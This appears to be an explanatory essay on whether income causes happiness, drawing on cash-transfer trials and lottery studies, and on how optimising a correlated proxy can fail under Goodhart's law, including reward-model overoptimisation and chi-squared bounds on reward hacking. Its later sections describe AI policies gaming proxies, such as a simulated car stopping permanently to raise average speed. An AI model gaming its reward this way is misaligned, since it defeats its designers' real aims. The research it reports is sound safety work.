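In rich countries, the two most comparable trials gave nearly opposite results. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, compared 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 who received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023 with another 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payment greatly reduced stress and improved access to food, but only for a short time. Mental health was no better after the first year, and by the second year Miller and colleagues could rule out even very small improvements.

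Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, report on a German trial in which 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 others received only small fees for answering surveys. All were aged 21 to 40 and living alone when the trial began, with net incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. Over the three years, the payments raised general life satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and people's sense of purpose by 0.25. A combined index of all three types of outcome was 0.38 higher during the payments and 0.36 higher 18 months after they stopped.

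Bohmann and colleagues think the effects lasted because recipients had changed their lives. They slept better, saw more of their friends, and felt more in control, but their satisfaction with income faded once the payments stopped. However, recipients had also saved about €450 a month more than the comparison group, or about €16,000 over three years. Eighteen months later, many presumably still had much of it, so the lasting benefit doesn't show that a period of higher income keeps helping people after the money is gone.

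There are other reasons to be careful with the German figures. The researchers registered a plan to measure stress from a hormone in hair samples, but too few people provided usable ones. They did not register the survey questions on wellbeing as outcomes in advance, although they fixed the questions before anyone knew who would be paid. More than two million people had applied to take part, and those who missed out knew about the payments they were not getting. On the broad measure of life satisfaction, about a quarter of the difference between the groups came from a decline among the unpaid, though Bohmann and colleagues consider disappointment an unlikely explanation.

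The researchers attribute the contrast with the American trial mainly to control over the money. The American payments went to households with three members on average, while each German recipient could decide alone how to spend theirs. The Americans also worked somewhat less when they received payments, while the Germans did not, and Germany's health insurance and safety net already covered many needs that the Americans may have had to spend their payments on. These explanations are plausible, but two trials that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered. The Americans were also poorer, and if extra money matters most to the poor, they should have gained more.

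Miller and colleagues paid nine times as many people as the German trial did, and the German team lists several other trials in rich countries that found no lasting improvement in mental health. One of these, *How effective is more money?* (Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues), tested one-off payments of $500 or $2,000 to Americans in poverty. Romero (2021) reports a small average gain in psychological wellbeing of 0.067 standard deviations across studies in rich countries, compared with 0.115 in poorer ones. The German result could be right for people who live alone and choose how to spend the money, but it's a poor basis for predicting the effects of a national scheme.

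### How the effects compare with the correlation

Lindqvist and colleagues compare lottery prizes with income by spreading each prize over 20 years, so that $100,000 becomes about $6,000 a year. On that basis, each doubling of income raises life satisfaction by 0.26 standard deviations. Among Swedes surveyed at one time, people with twice the income have life satisfaction 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations higher.

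The table compares this with the other evidence. The predictions for the German and American trials use the Swedish slopes, and the mental health predictions are rough conversions from euros and dollars.

| Evidence | Outcome | Effect of the money | Difference the correlation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries, per doubling | Life satisfaction | 0.26 SD | 0.24 to 0.35 SD |
| Cash transfers in poor countries, per doubling | Points on a 0–10 scale | 0.14 | 0.3 |
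| German trial, 62% more income | Life satisfaction | 0.35 SD | 0.17 to 0.24 SD |
| German trial | Mental health | 0.31 SD | about 0.07 SD |
| American trial, after the first year | Mental health | below 0.03 SD | about 0.05 SD |

The row for poor countries uses the Happier Lives Institute's estimate for cash transfers and the slope across individuals worldwide, both described earlier. It suggests that about half the correlation is causal. In Sweden, the causal share for life satisfaction looks closer to all of the correlation, but the 95% range for the lottery effect runs from about 0.25 to 1.7 times the central estimate. For happiness and mental health, Lindqvist and colleagues put the causal effect at only a third of the slope.

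So the answer depends on which kind of wellbeing is the target. More money seems to improve how people rate their lives about as much as the correlation suggests, but it improves their feelings much less. In Killingsworth's phone reports, people with twice the income score about 1.2 points higher out of 100. If the Swedish ratio of one third also applied there, doubling someone's income would make them happier by 0.4 points. The measures differ, so this only indicates the scale.

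Among Swedes in the bottom third of incomes, lottery money had a smaller effect on every measure than the slope between income and happiness predicts. In the upper two thirds, the effect was similar to the prediction. Illness and unemployment, which a lottery win doesn't remove, probably account for much of the unhappiness that goes with a very low income in Sweden.

### When the neighbours gain too

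A lottery winner becomes richer both in absolute terms and relative to the neighbours. Lindqvist and colleagues therefore say that their results may not help to settle the Easterlin debate, which is partly about whether absolute or relative income matters for happiness.

Ten households on a street have the same income. Each household's happiness rises with its own income and falls as the others' incomes rise:

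$$H_i = a + 0.3\,\log_2 y_i - 0.24 \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\log_2 y_j$$

Here $y_i$ is the household's own income, and the last term is 0.24 times the street's average log income. Since 0.24 is 80% of 0.3, 80% of the benefit of a higher income comes from being ahead of the average. When one household doubles its income, it gains 0.3 points, but the street's average log income rises by 0.1, which lowers every household's happiness by 0.024 points.

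| | Household that doubles | Each other household | Whole street |
|---|---|---|---|
| One household doubles its income | +0.276 | −0.024 | +0.06 |
| All ten double their incomes | +0.06 | none left | +0.6 |

A household that doubled its income alone would become 0.276 points happier, but if all ten households doubled theirs, each would gain only 0.06 points. Suppose that doubling an income takes overtime that reduces the household's happiness by 0.1 points. Each household would still choose the overtime, whatever the others did, and all ten would end up 0.04 points less happy than before.

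Randomisation doesn't reveal this problem. If a researcher picked one household by lot, doubled its income and compared it with its neighbours, the difference would be 0.276 + 0.024 = 0.3 points, which counts the neighbours' loss as part of the benefit. That is five times what each household gains when everyone's income doubles. An experiment can therefore rule out confounding and reverse causation and still be wrong about the effect of raising everyone's income.

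Some researchers have looked for such losses by surveying people who live near recipients of cash transfers but receive nothing themselves. In a 2021 draft of their review, McGuire and colleagues report that two studies found these people worse off, but the average effect was close to zero and not significant. They call for more research.

This is encouraging, though a small loss per neighbour is hard to detect. In the example, one household's good fortune lowers each neighbour's life satisfaction by about 0.012 standard deviations. That is far too little for an ordinary trial to detect, yet the nine losses together cancel most of the gain. A better test would pay half the households on the street. The others would each lose 0.12 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which a large trial could detect.

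An average effect on neighbours near zero may also combine envy with real benefits, because recipients spend money in local shops and share some of it. In the German trial, they gave about €90 a month more than the comparison group to charities, friends and family. The combined effect is relevant to a government deciding whether to pay such transfers, but not to the question of what happens when everybody's income rises, because there would be no poorer neighbours left to share with.

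Evidence from Norway isolates the effect of comparing incomes. Norwegian tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so people could look up what their neighbours, colleagues and relatives earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, the economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020) that after the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

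Easier searching made nobody richer, so the extra gap in happiness must come from something other than what money buys. If the 29% is right, comparisons that the website made possible account for 0.29 ÷ 1.29, or about 22%, of the later gap. The full share due to comparison is probably larger, since Norwegians could already see each other's cars and houses. But we can't tell from a wider gap what happened to average happiness, because richer people may have gained about as much as poorer people lost. The study also doesn't show what would happen if all Norwegians became richer together.

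The weight on comparison in the street example is an assumption, and we can check it only loosely against long-run national trends. Founders Pledge converted those trends to 0.07 or 0.17 points per doubling of a country's income, compared with 0.3 across individuals. If comparison alone explained the shortfall, its weight would be about 77% or 43%. But the statistical uncertainty in the trends is so wide that they are consistent with any weight from 0% to 100%.

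### Raising one income and raising everyone's

Comparison with other people is one reason the effect of more income on an individual can differ from its effect on a population, and prices are another. Paying €1,200 a month to 107 people scattered across Germany gave landlords no reason to raise rents, but paying it to every tenant in Berlin would.

A national basic income would need taxes, so its effect on wellbeing would include what the taxpayers lose. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, around 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, and the researchers didn't count any effect on the donors. Lottery studies can't measure the taxpayers' loss either, because prizes only make people richer. Lindqvist and colleagues note that losing money may affect people differently from gaining it. If a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, as it appears to during recessions,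 a tax-funded transfer achieves less than the trials suggest, unless the taxpayers are so rich that they hardly notice the loss.

Households can also gain more when everyone gets richer than when only one does, because a richer country has more to spend on public services. If doubling everyone's income in the street example also paid for a clinic worth 0.25 points to each household, every household would gain 0.31 points, slightly more than one that got rich alone. So the individual effect doesn't determine the collective one, even when researchers have measured it perfectly.

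Anyone who designs an objective has to work out whose income or score will change, and what will happen to everyone else's. Suppose a company tests a CV-writing tool on a random tenth of its users and finds that they get more interviews. The result is real, and a user would be sensible to want the tool. But if employers hold a fixed number of interviews, those users took their extra interviews from other applicants, and giving the tool to everyone would leave the total unchanged. The company could check this by giving the tool to all job seekers in some towns and none in others, then comparing whole towns.

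Researchers can use the same design for money, paying every household in some villages and comparing them with villages where nobody was paid. This measures the combined effect of the money itself and any resulting envy, sharing and changes in local prices. It leaves out the effects of people comparing themselves with those outside the village, such as people on television, and of the taxes that would fund a national scheme. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to grow, so the only direct evidence on raising everyone's income comes from national data, which cover few countries and give estimates with wide margins of error.

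## What selecting on a proxy does to its correlation with the target

The correlations between income and happiness come from surveys, which measure people as they are. An optimiser instead looks for the cases with the highest proxy scores, which statisticians call *selection*. Selection changes only which cases we look at, not anyone's income or happiness, but that is enough to weaken the correlation between proxy and target, even if the original correlation was accurate.

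### Regression to the mean

Suppose a magazine wants to interview the happiest people in a country but can see only their incomes. If log income and happiness jointly follow a bell curve with correlation $r$, and someone's log income is $p$ standard deviations above average, then:

$$\text{expected happiness} = r \times p \ \text{ standard deviations above average}$$

Because $r$ is below 1, expected happiness is always closer to the average than income is. This is *regression to the mean*.

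About one person in 30,000 has an income 4 standard deviations above average. In Killingsworth's phone data $r$ is 0.09, so the magazine should expect such a person to be 0.36 standard deviations happier than average, or at about the 64th percentile. More than a third of people that rich would be less happy than the average person. If $r$ were 0.8, their expected happiness would be 3.2 standard deviations above average. About one person in 1,500 is that happy, so their happiness would still be much less exceptional than their income.

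The richest person is unlikely to be the happiest. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Their combined scores are 5.5 and 6, so the wealthiest person probably comes from the larger group, although its members are less intelligent. Happiness likewise depends on much besides income, and the many people who are well off include more who are lucky in everything else than the few who are richest do.

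If the magazine knows only people's incomes, it should still interview the richest. With bell curves, expected happiness keeps rising with income, so strict selection does no harm, although regression to the mean makes the people selected less exceptional in happiness than in income.

### Different winners at the extreme

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies the same idea to what people mean by happiness. People agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, but which countries are happiest depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report positive emotions, and African countries when they say how meaningful their lives are. Australia does well when the measure is low depression.

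Alexander imagines two people who learned the word "happy" from the same everyday examples, but one came to give more weight to life ratings and the other to positive emotions. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree in 99.9% of cases and never notice that they have different concepts. But they would disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica, and the examples they learned from can't settle the question.

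A government that maximised life ratings would try to become like Finland, and one that maximised positive emotion would try to become like Costa Rica. Either would probably be a good place to live, because whatever scores highest on one of two correlated measures usually scores well on the other. Alexander doubts that this holds at much greater extremes. People with very strong grips still have strong arms, but when he imagines moral theories taken to their limits, one theory's ideal world is abominable according to another.

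*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* argues that positive emotion and meaning are opposed everywhere, not just at the extremes, because the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity. But the most meaningful life is itself an extreme, so this doesn't show that ordinary people have to give up positive emotion to find meaning.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

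Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the target. They call the magazine's problem *regressional* Goodhart. If a proxy is the target plus random noise, selecting high proxy scores also selects large noise. No measure is exact, so this can't be avoided entirely. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law doesn't seem to have been about this. The objection is fair, because the central banks' measures of money collapsed, whereas here the target only falls short of the proxy by a predictable amount.

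In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches values at which the old relation no longer holds. One cause is a formula that was too simple. Suppose the true gain in happiness is $1.2d - 0.05d^2$ points after $d$ doublings of income from $15,000. A straight line with a slope of 1.2 overestimates this gain by only 0.8 points after four doublings, at $240,000, an error a survey could easily miss. But the true gain peaks after 12 doublings, at about $61 million, and falls to zero after 24.

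The relation between proxy and target can also change at some boundary. For example, a family might become rich enough to attract kidnappers, and then have worries that a survey of people with ordinary incomes would not pick up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolating within the data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond them. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

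*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes instead of choosing among existing cases. In the made-up town where health confounded income and happiness, curing everyone would shrink the happiness gap between high and low earners from 0.6 points to 0.2. Income would then predict happiness less well, although both groups would be happier. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. The scores on two tests then correlate less, but the pupils may be no worse off.

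Other interventions raise the proxy without improving the target. If happier people earn more because they work more productively, a company could get the same productivity from better machines. Pay might then rise without anyone becoming happier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in AI training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. If a reward model learns to favour length, training against it will produce longer answers that are no more informative.

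*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Suppose a government pays mayors a bonus when household incomes rise. A mayor could persuade parents to hire each other for childcare. Recorded incomes would rise, but the children would get the same care as before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

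An adversary can exploit a proxy, even without a bonus, if it knows how someone will use the proxy to choose. If a ministry plans to copy whatever the fastest-growing towns have in common, a casino company can open branches in towns where it expects incomes to jump. The ministry will then find casinos in its most successful towns and recommend them to the rest.

These variants often occur together. For example, the childcare trick is causal as well as adversarial, because it raises income in a way unrelated to wellbeing.

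### Benign, weak and strong

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens to the target as selection becomes ever stricter. They treat the proxy $M$ as the target $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

To represent optimisation, they keep only the cases in which $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, and then raise the threshold. They distinguish four outcomes:

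| Outcome | Average target among the cases kept | Correlation among the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

When target and error follow bell curves around zero, the outcome is benign. Writing $a$ for the variance of the target, $b$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance, the average target at a high threshold is approximately:

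$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5625$ and $c = 0$, the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.8, and the fraction is 0.64. A threshold 4 standard deviations above this proxy's mean is $m = 5$, so the formula gives a target of 3.2, the same as the simple rule $r \times p$ gave.

If target and error are related, the fraction changes. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, it is 0.67 when they are unrelated, 0.62 when $c = 0.3$, and 0.78 when $c = -0.3$. A negative covariance raises the fraction because the proxy then tends to understate the best cases. The sign of the fraction depends only on $a + c$, the covariance between target and proxy. With bell curves, then, the target keeps rising however hard one selects, as long as the correlation is positive. This result is the strongest mathematical support for using a proxy as an objective because it correlates with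 the target.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation among the remaining cases falls towards zero. The exact values for an initial correlation of 0.8 are:

| Cases kept | Average target (standard deviations above the mean) | Correlation among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top half | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Top 16% | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Top 2.3% | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| Top 1 in 740 | 2.63 | 0.33 |
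| Top 1 in 32,000 | 3.38 | 0.28 |

Selecting on a proxy lowers its correlation with the target because the selected cases have nearly the same proxy score, while everything else that affects the target varies as much as before. The proxy can therefore explain little of the remaining difference in the target. The slope stays the same, so one more unit of the proxy still goes with the same increase in the target. The American Mathematical Society describes the same effect in survey research, where cutting off the extremes of a variable lowers its correlations but does not change its regression slopes.

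A weak correlation between income and happiness among millionaires therefore wouldn't show that money had stopped making a difference. Researchers would have to check whether the slope had flattened too.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The outcome can be much worse when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

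$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\xi > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

The table below shows the difference for a target spread evenly from 0 to 10, like a life satisfaction score. Each proxy is the target plus an error that is unrelated to it and has a standard deviation of about 1.5. In the first column, the error follows a bell curve. In the second, it follows an exponential distribution, in which errors become rarer by the same factor with each further point. In the last, it follows a power law, in which errors become about 5.7 times rarer each time their size doubles. All three proxies have a correlation of 0.89 with the target.

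| Proxy score must exceed | Average target, bell-curve error | Average target, exponential error | Average target, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 12 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

When the proxy's error follows a bell curve, the average target value approaches its maximum as the selection threshold rises. With exponential error, the average levels off at 8.5, which is a weak Goodhart effect. With power-law error, it rises at first, then falls back towards 5, the average without selection. At a threshold of 10, the power-law proxy looks better than the exponential one.

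The reason is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations also exceed 5, so a very high proxy score most likely combines a fairly large error with a high target. With the power law in the table, 57% of errors above 4 points also exceed 5. An enormous score is then most likely due to one enormous error, and the target can have any value.

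El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the correlation can even turn negative among the cases with the highest proxy scores. In the example, people whose wellbeing (the target) is 10 need an error of more than 10 to score above 20 on the proxy, and people whose wellbeing is 0 need an error of more than 20. Large power-law errors exceed the minimum needed by an average amount roughly proportional to that minimum. Among people who score above 20, those with wellbeing of 0 therefore average about 33 on the proxy, while those with wellbeing of 10 average about 27.

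El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case strong because they define "strong" and "weak" by the correlation between proxy and target. It is only weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definitions, because the target returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error is unrelated to the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the target's average returns to its unselected value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the target's average rises without limit. When both have heavy tails, the result depends mostly on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both follow power laws and the target's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top cases approaches 1, so stricter selection makes the proxy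 more reliable.

One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay that led to the paper, objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the starting point may be bad. An AI system that is no better aligned with its developers' aims after training than before is not a success.

### When error and target are related

Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the target, which is rarely true. Another commenter on the essay gave the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would no longer do so if artificial faces outnumbered human ones. That kind of error depends on how far someone has changed the world, so random noise is a poor model of it. The essay's defenders agreed that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but said they were trying to model the regressional kind.

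If the error depends on the target, light-tailed errors no longer guarantee that the target keeps rising as selection gets harder. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target follows a bell curve and the proxy is exact except when the target is within one standard deviation of average. In those ordinary cases, the error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A proxy score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to an ordinary case with a large error, because the proxy is exact for the best cases, so they can score 10 only if their target is 10, which is far rarer. Kwa and colleagues put the average target at 0 in the limit. It should approach 1, because selection still favours the best of the ordinary cases, but their main point stands: the target stops rising, even though the proxy is unbiased and its errors have light tails.

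Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the target can't fall below zero and the proxy's errors tend to be larger when the target is lower. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average target among the selected cases falls to zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the rule that lighter tails are safer fails here. This happens because, when large errors are rare overall, only a case with an extremely low target is likely to produce one.

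In the worst case, the average value of the target falls without limit as selection on the proxy increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case where this happens even though the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, because the error has a heavier tail where the target is lower. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the target's, the correlation is 0.995.

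Income could have errors of this kind. In Christiano's scenario of manipulated investors, the gap between recorded and real wealth might be greatest for the people who had lost the most control over their money. Selecting for the largest recorded fortunes would then pick out those people.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less extreme case. They draw 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and score each by how well it satisfies a simulated user. The measured score underestimates how much past recommendations change the user's tastes, but its correlation with the true score is 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986, while the best true score among all the versions is 56,539. A correlation of 0.8 therefore doesn't rule out such a failure, though we can't infer how common these failures are from a simulation built to show that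 they are possible.

### What ordinary data reveal about the tails

A correlation of 0.89 fitted all three columns of the table above, so an optimiser can't tell from the coefficient alone which column applies. That depends on the tails and on how the error varies with the target. A large survey estimates a correlation well but contains few extreme cases. Among 1,000 people, we would expect about three errors above 10 points with the power law and about one with the exponential distribution. A researcher could easily mistake one distribution for the other, although at a threshold of 50 the average target is 5.5 with the power law and 8.5 with the exponential.

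A larger survey would help only if someone could measure the errors, and nobody can do that for latent wellbeing. Researchers could compare one survey measure with another, but the comparison would not reveal a fault that both share.

The reward models used to train chatbots are easier to study, because researchers can generate as many cases as they like. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked close to bell curves, and one was ambiguous. A search for texts with unusually high scores found only modest scores. This is some evidence of light tails, but the researchers measured the rewards and not the errors in them, and no search could cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

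Kwa and colleagues note that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimising rewards like these can reduce quality, which should never happen if light tails were enough to prevent it. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, though the reward models in that study may also have had heavier tails.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't know in advance which case they are in, because they can't write down the true goal and so can't measure how far the proxy departs from it. It concludes that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since a proxy leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained and errors can grow in any of them. The first claim is convincing, but the mathematics doesn't fully support the second, because not knowing whether an error has a heavy tail isn't evidence that it does. That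 same uncertainty also means that a high correlation can't be cited as proof that the benign case applies.

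## How far a given correlation lets an optimiser go

If a proxy has correlated highly with the target in the situations people have observed, someone who only slightly changes the mix of those situations can't do much harm. Researchers in reinforcement learning have derived a formula for the worst possible result, given the correlation and the size of the change.

### Hacking a correlated proxy

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers usually choose a proxy with some existing behaviour in mind, such as the way people drive now. They call this behaviour the *base policy*. A measure is a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward (the target) across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The base policy therefore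 determines the reference distribution.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies, such as the opposite of what the designer wants. It also excludes cases where true reward rises less than hoped. If a government raised incomes and happiness rose half as much as it had hoped, that would not be reward hacking, but it would be if people ended up less happy than before.

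One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars join a motorway among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving the two are correlated. But when the researchers optimised average speed, a self-driving car stopped permanently on the slip road. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose, while the cars stuck behind waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the original correlation gave no information about what would happen if a car did.

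A reward model can also be a correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

To limit the harm from a step, we need a measure of its size. Laidlaw and colleagues use the *chi-squared divergence*. Write $p(x)$ for the share of the time that the base policy spends in situation $x$, and $q(x)$ for the new policy's share:

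$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}$$

For each situation, we square the change in its share, divide by the original share $p(x)$, and add up the results. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Because we divide by $p(x)$, a given increase adds more to the divergence when the original share is small. If a driver goes from braking hard at 50% of junctions to 99%, the divergence is 0.96. If the driver goes from 1% to 50% instead, the share changes by the same 49 percentage points, but the divergence is about 24. If the base policy never brakes hard, $p(x)$ is zero and any hard braking makes the divergence infinite.

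Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually discourage large changes with a different measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which gives less weight to increases in rare behaviour. By this measure, the second driver's change is only about 2.5 times as large as the first's, compared with 25 times by chi-squared.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing policies by the situations they lead to, as well as by their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose, but the small differences add up and the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

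### The guarantee

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case. They measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations under the base policy. If the correlation is $r$ and the new policy raises the average proxy by $k$, then:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,k \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-k^2}$$

The first term, $r\,k$, is the gain predicted by a straight-line fit to the proxy. The second is the most by which the true gain could fall short of that prediction. Its first factor, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, reflects how much of the true reward the proxy leaves unexplained, and equals 0.6 when $r$ is 0.8. The other factor depends on how much the policy has changed behaviour beyond what was needed to raise the proxy. It is zero if the relative frequency of each situation changes linearly with its proxy score.

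Liu and colleagues derive the formula by imagining an opponent who sees the new policy and then chooses the true reward that makes it look worst. This reward only has to have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. Because they solve the opponent's problem exactly, nobody can prove a better guarantee from $r$, $k$ and $\chi^2$ alone. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly weaker guarantee.

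The correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be in situations that the base policy never visits, so no guarantee of this kind can cover those situations, however high the correlation is.

### Shifting a whole bell curve

Suppose the proxy follows a bell curve under the base policy, and the optimiser raises every case by $k$ standard deviations. The divergence is then:

$$\chi^2 = e^{k^2}-1$$

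With a correlation of 0.8, the results are:

| Rise in the proxy, $k$ | Gain predicted by a straight line | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1.34 | 1.07 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1.60 | −2.6 |

The guarantee is highest when the proxy rises by about 0.77 standard deviations, and it disappears at about 1.34. A much better proxy, with a correlation of 0.995, extends this limit only to about 2.5 standard deviations, because the divergence grows so fast with $k$.

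These figures are worst cases and not forecasts. If proxy and target jointly follow bell curves, a shift of 2 standard deviations raises the target by 1.6, exactly as the straight line predicts, provided that the relation is causal. The result of −2.6 requires a very particular relation between them:

| Proxy score | Target on a straight line | Target in the worst case for $k = 2$ | Share of cases above this score before the shift | Share after |
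|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 | −1.7 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 4 | 3.2 | −30.4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

In the worst case, the target rises with the proxy almost as usual up to a proxy score of about 2, a range that includes nearly all the original cases. It then bends sharply downwards. A survey of 1,000 people would include only one or two cases above 3, so it could easily miss the bend. After the shift, about one case in six is above 3.

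### Applying the formula to income

In Killingsworth's phone data, the correlation between log income and happiness is 0.09, so the guarantee disappears once log income shifts by about 0.13 standard deviations. The slope and correlation he reports imply that one standard deviation of natural log income is about 0.8, which makes this shift a rise of roughly 11% in everyone's income. Multiplying everyone's income by fifty is far beyond the range in which the formula guarantees anything.

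For income, the worst case is too pessimistic for two reasons. The formula assumes that a hidden bend in the relation could account for all the variation in happiness that the correlation with income leaves unexplained, but we know that most of this variation comes from other things. Average happiness in the phone data also lies close to a straight line across the income brackets, so a sharp bend within the observed range is implausible. Someone who has seen the whole graph can therefore justify a larger step within that range than someone who knows only the correlation.

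The formula also doesn't account for the limits of the scale. If life satisfaction averages 7 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it can't fall by more than 3.5 standard deviations, let alone 30.

In another way, the calculation is too optimistic. It describes each situation by income alone, although a rich ill person and a rich healthy person are in different situations. In the earlier example of a town where health confounded income and happiness, a council that raised incomes without curing anyone would make the combination of high income and poor health more common. If health has a correlation of $\rho$ with the proxy and stays the same while the proxy rises, the divergence for the bell curve becomes:

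$$\chi^2 = e^{k^2/(1-\rho^2)}-1$$

With $r = 0.8$, $k = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.29 to about zero. An optimiser who leaves out the confounders will therefore underestimate the step's size.

### Results in simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a training method based on their version of the guarantee. It maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Besides the traffic simulator, they used a simulated pandemic, in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy mainly rewards spending less on insulin. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward.

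The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

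Without a penalty, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in every simulation. This doesn't show how common hacking is, because the researchers tuned the training to make it occur. With the penalty, every policy did better than the base policy. The researchers didn't train the language model on the "true" reward, which came from a larger reward model, because they found that a model could hack that reward too with enough optimisation.

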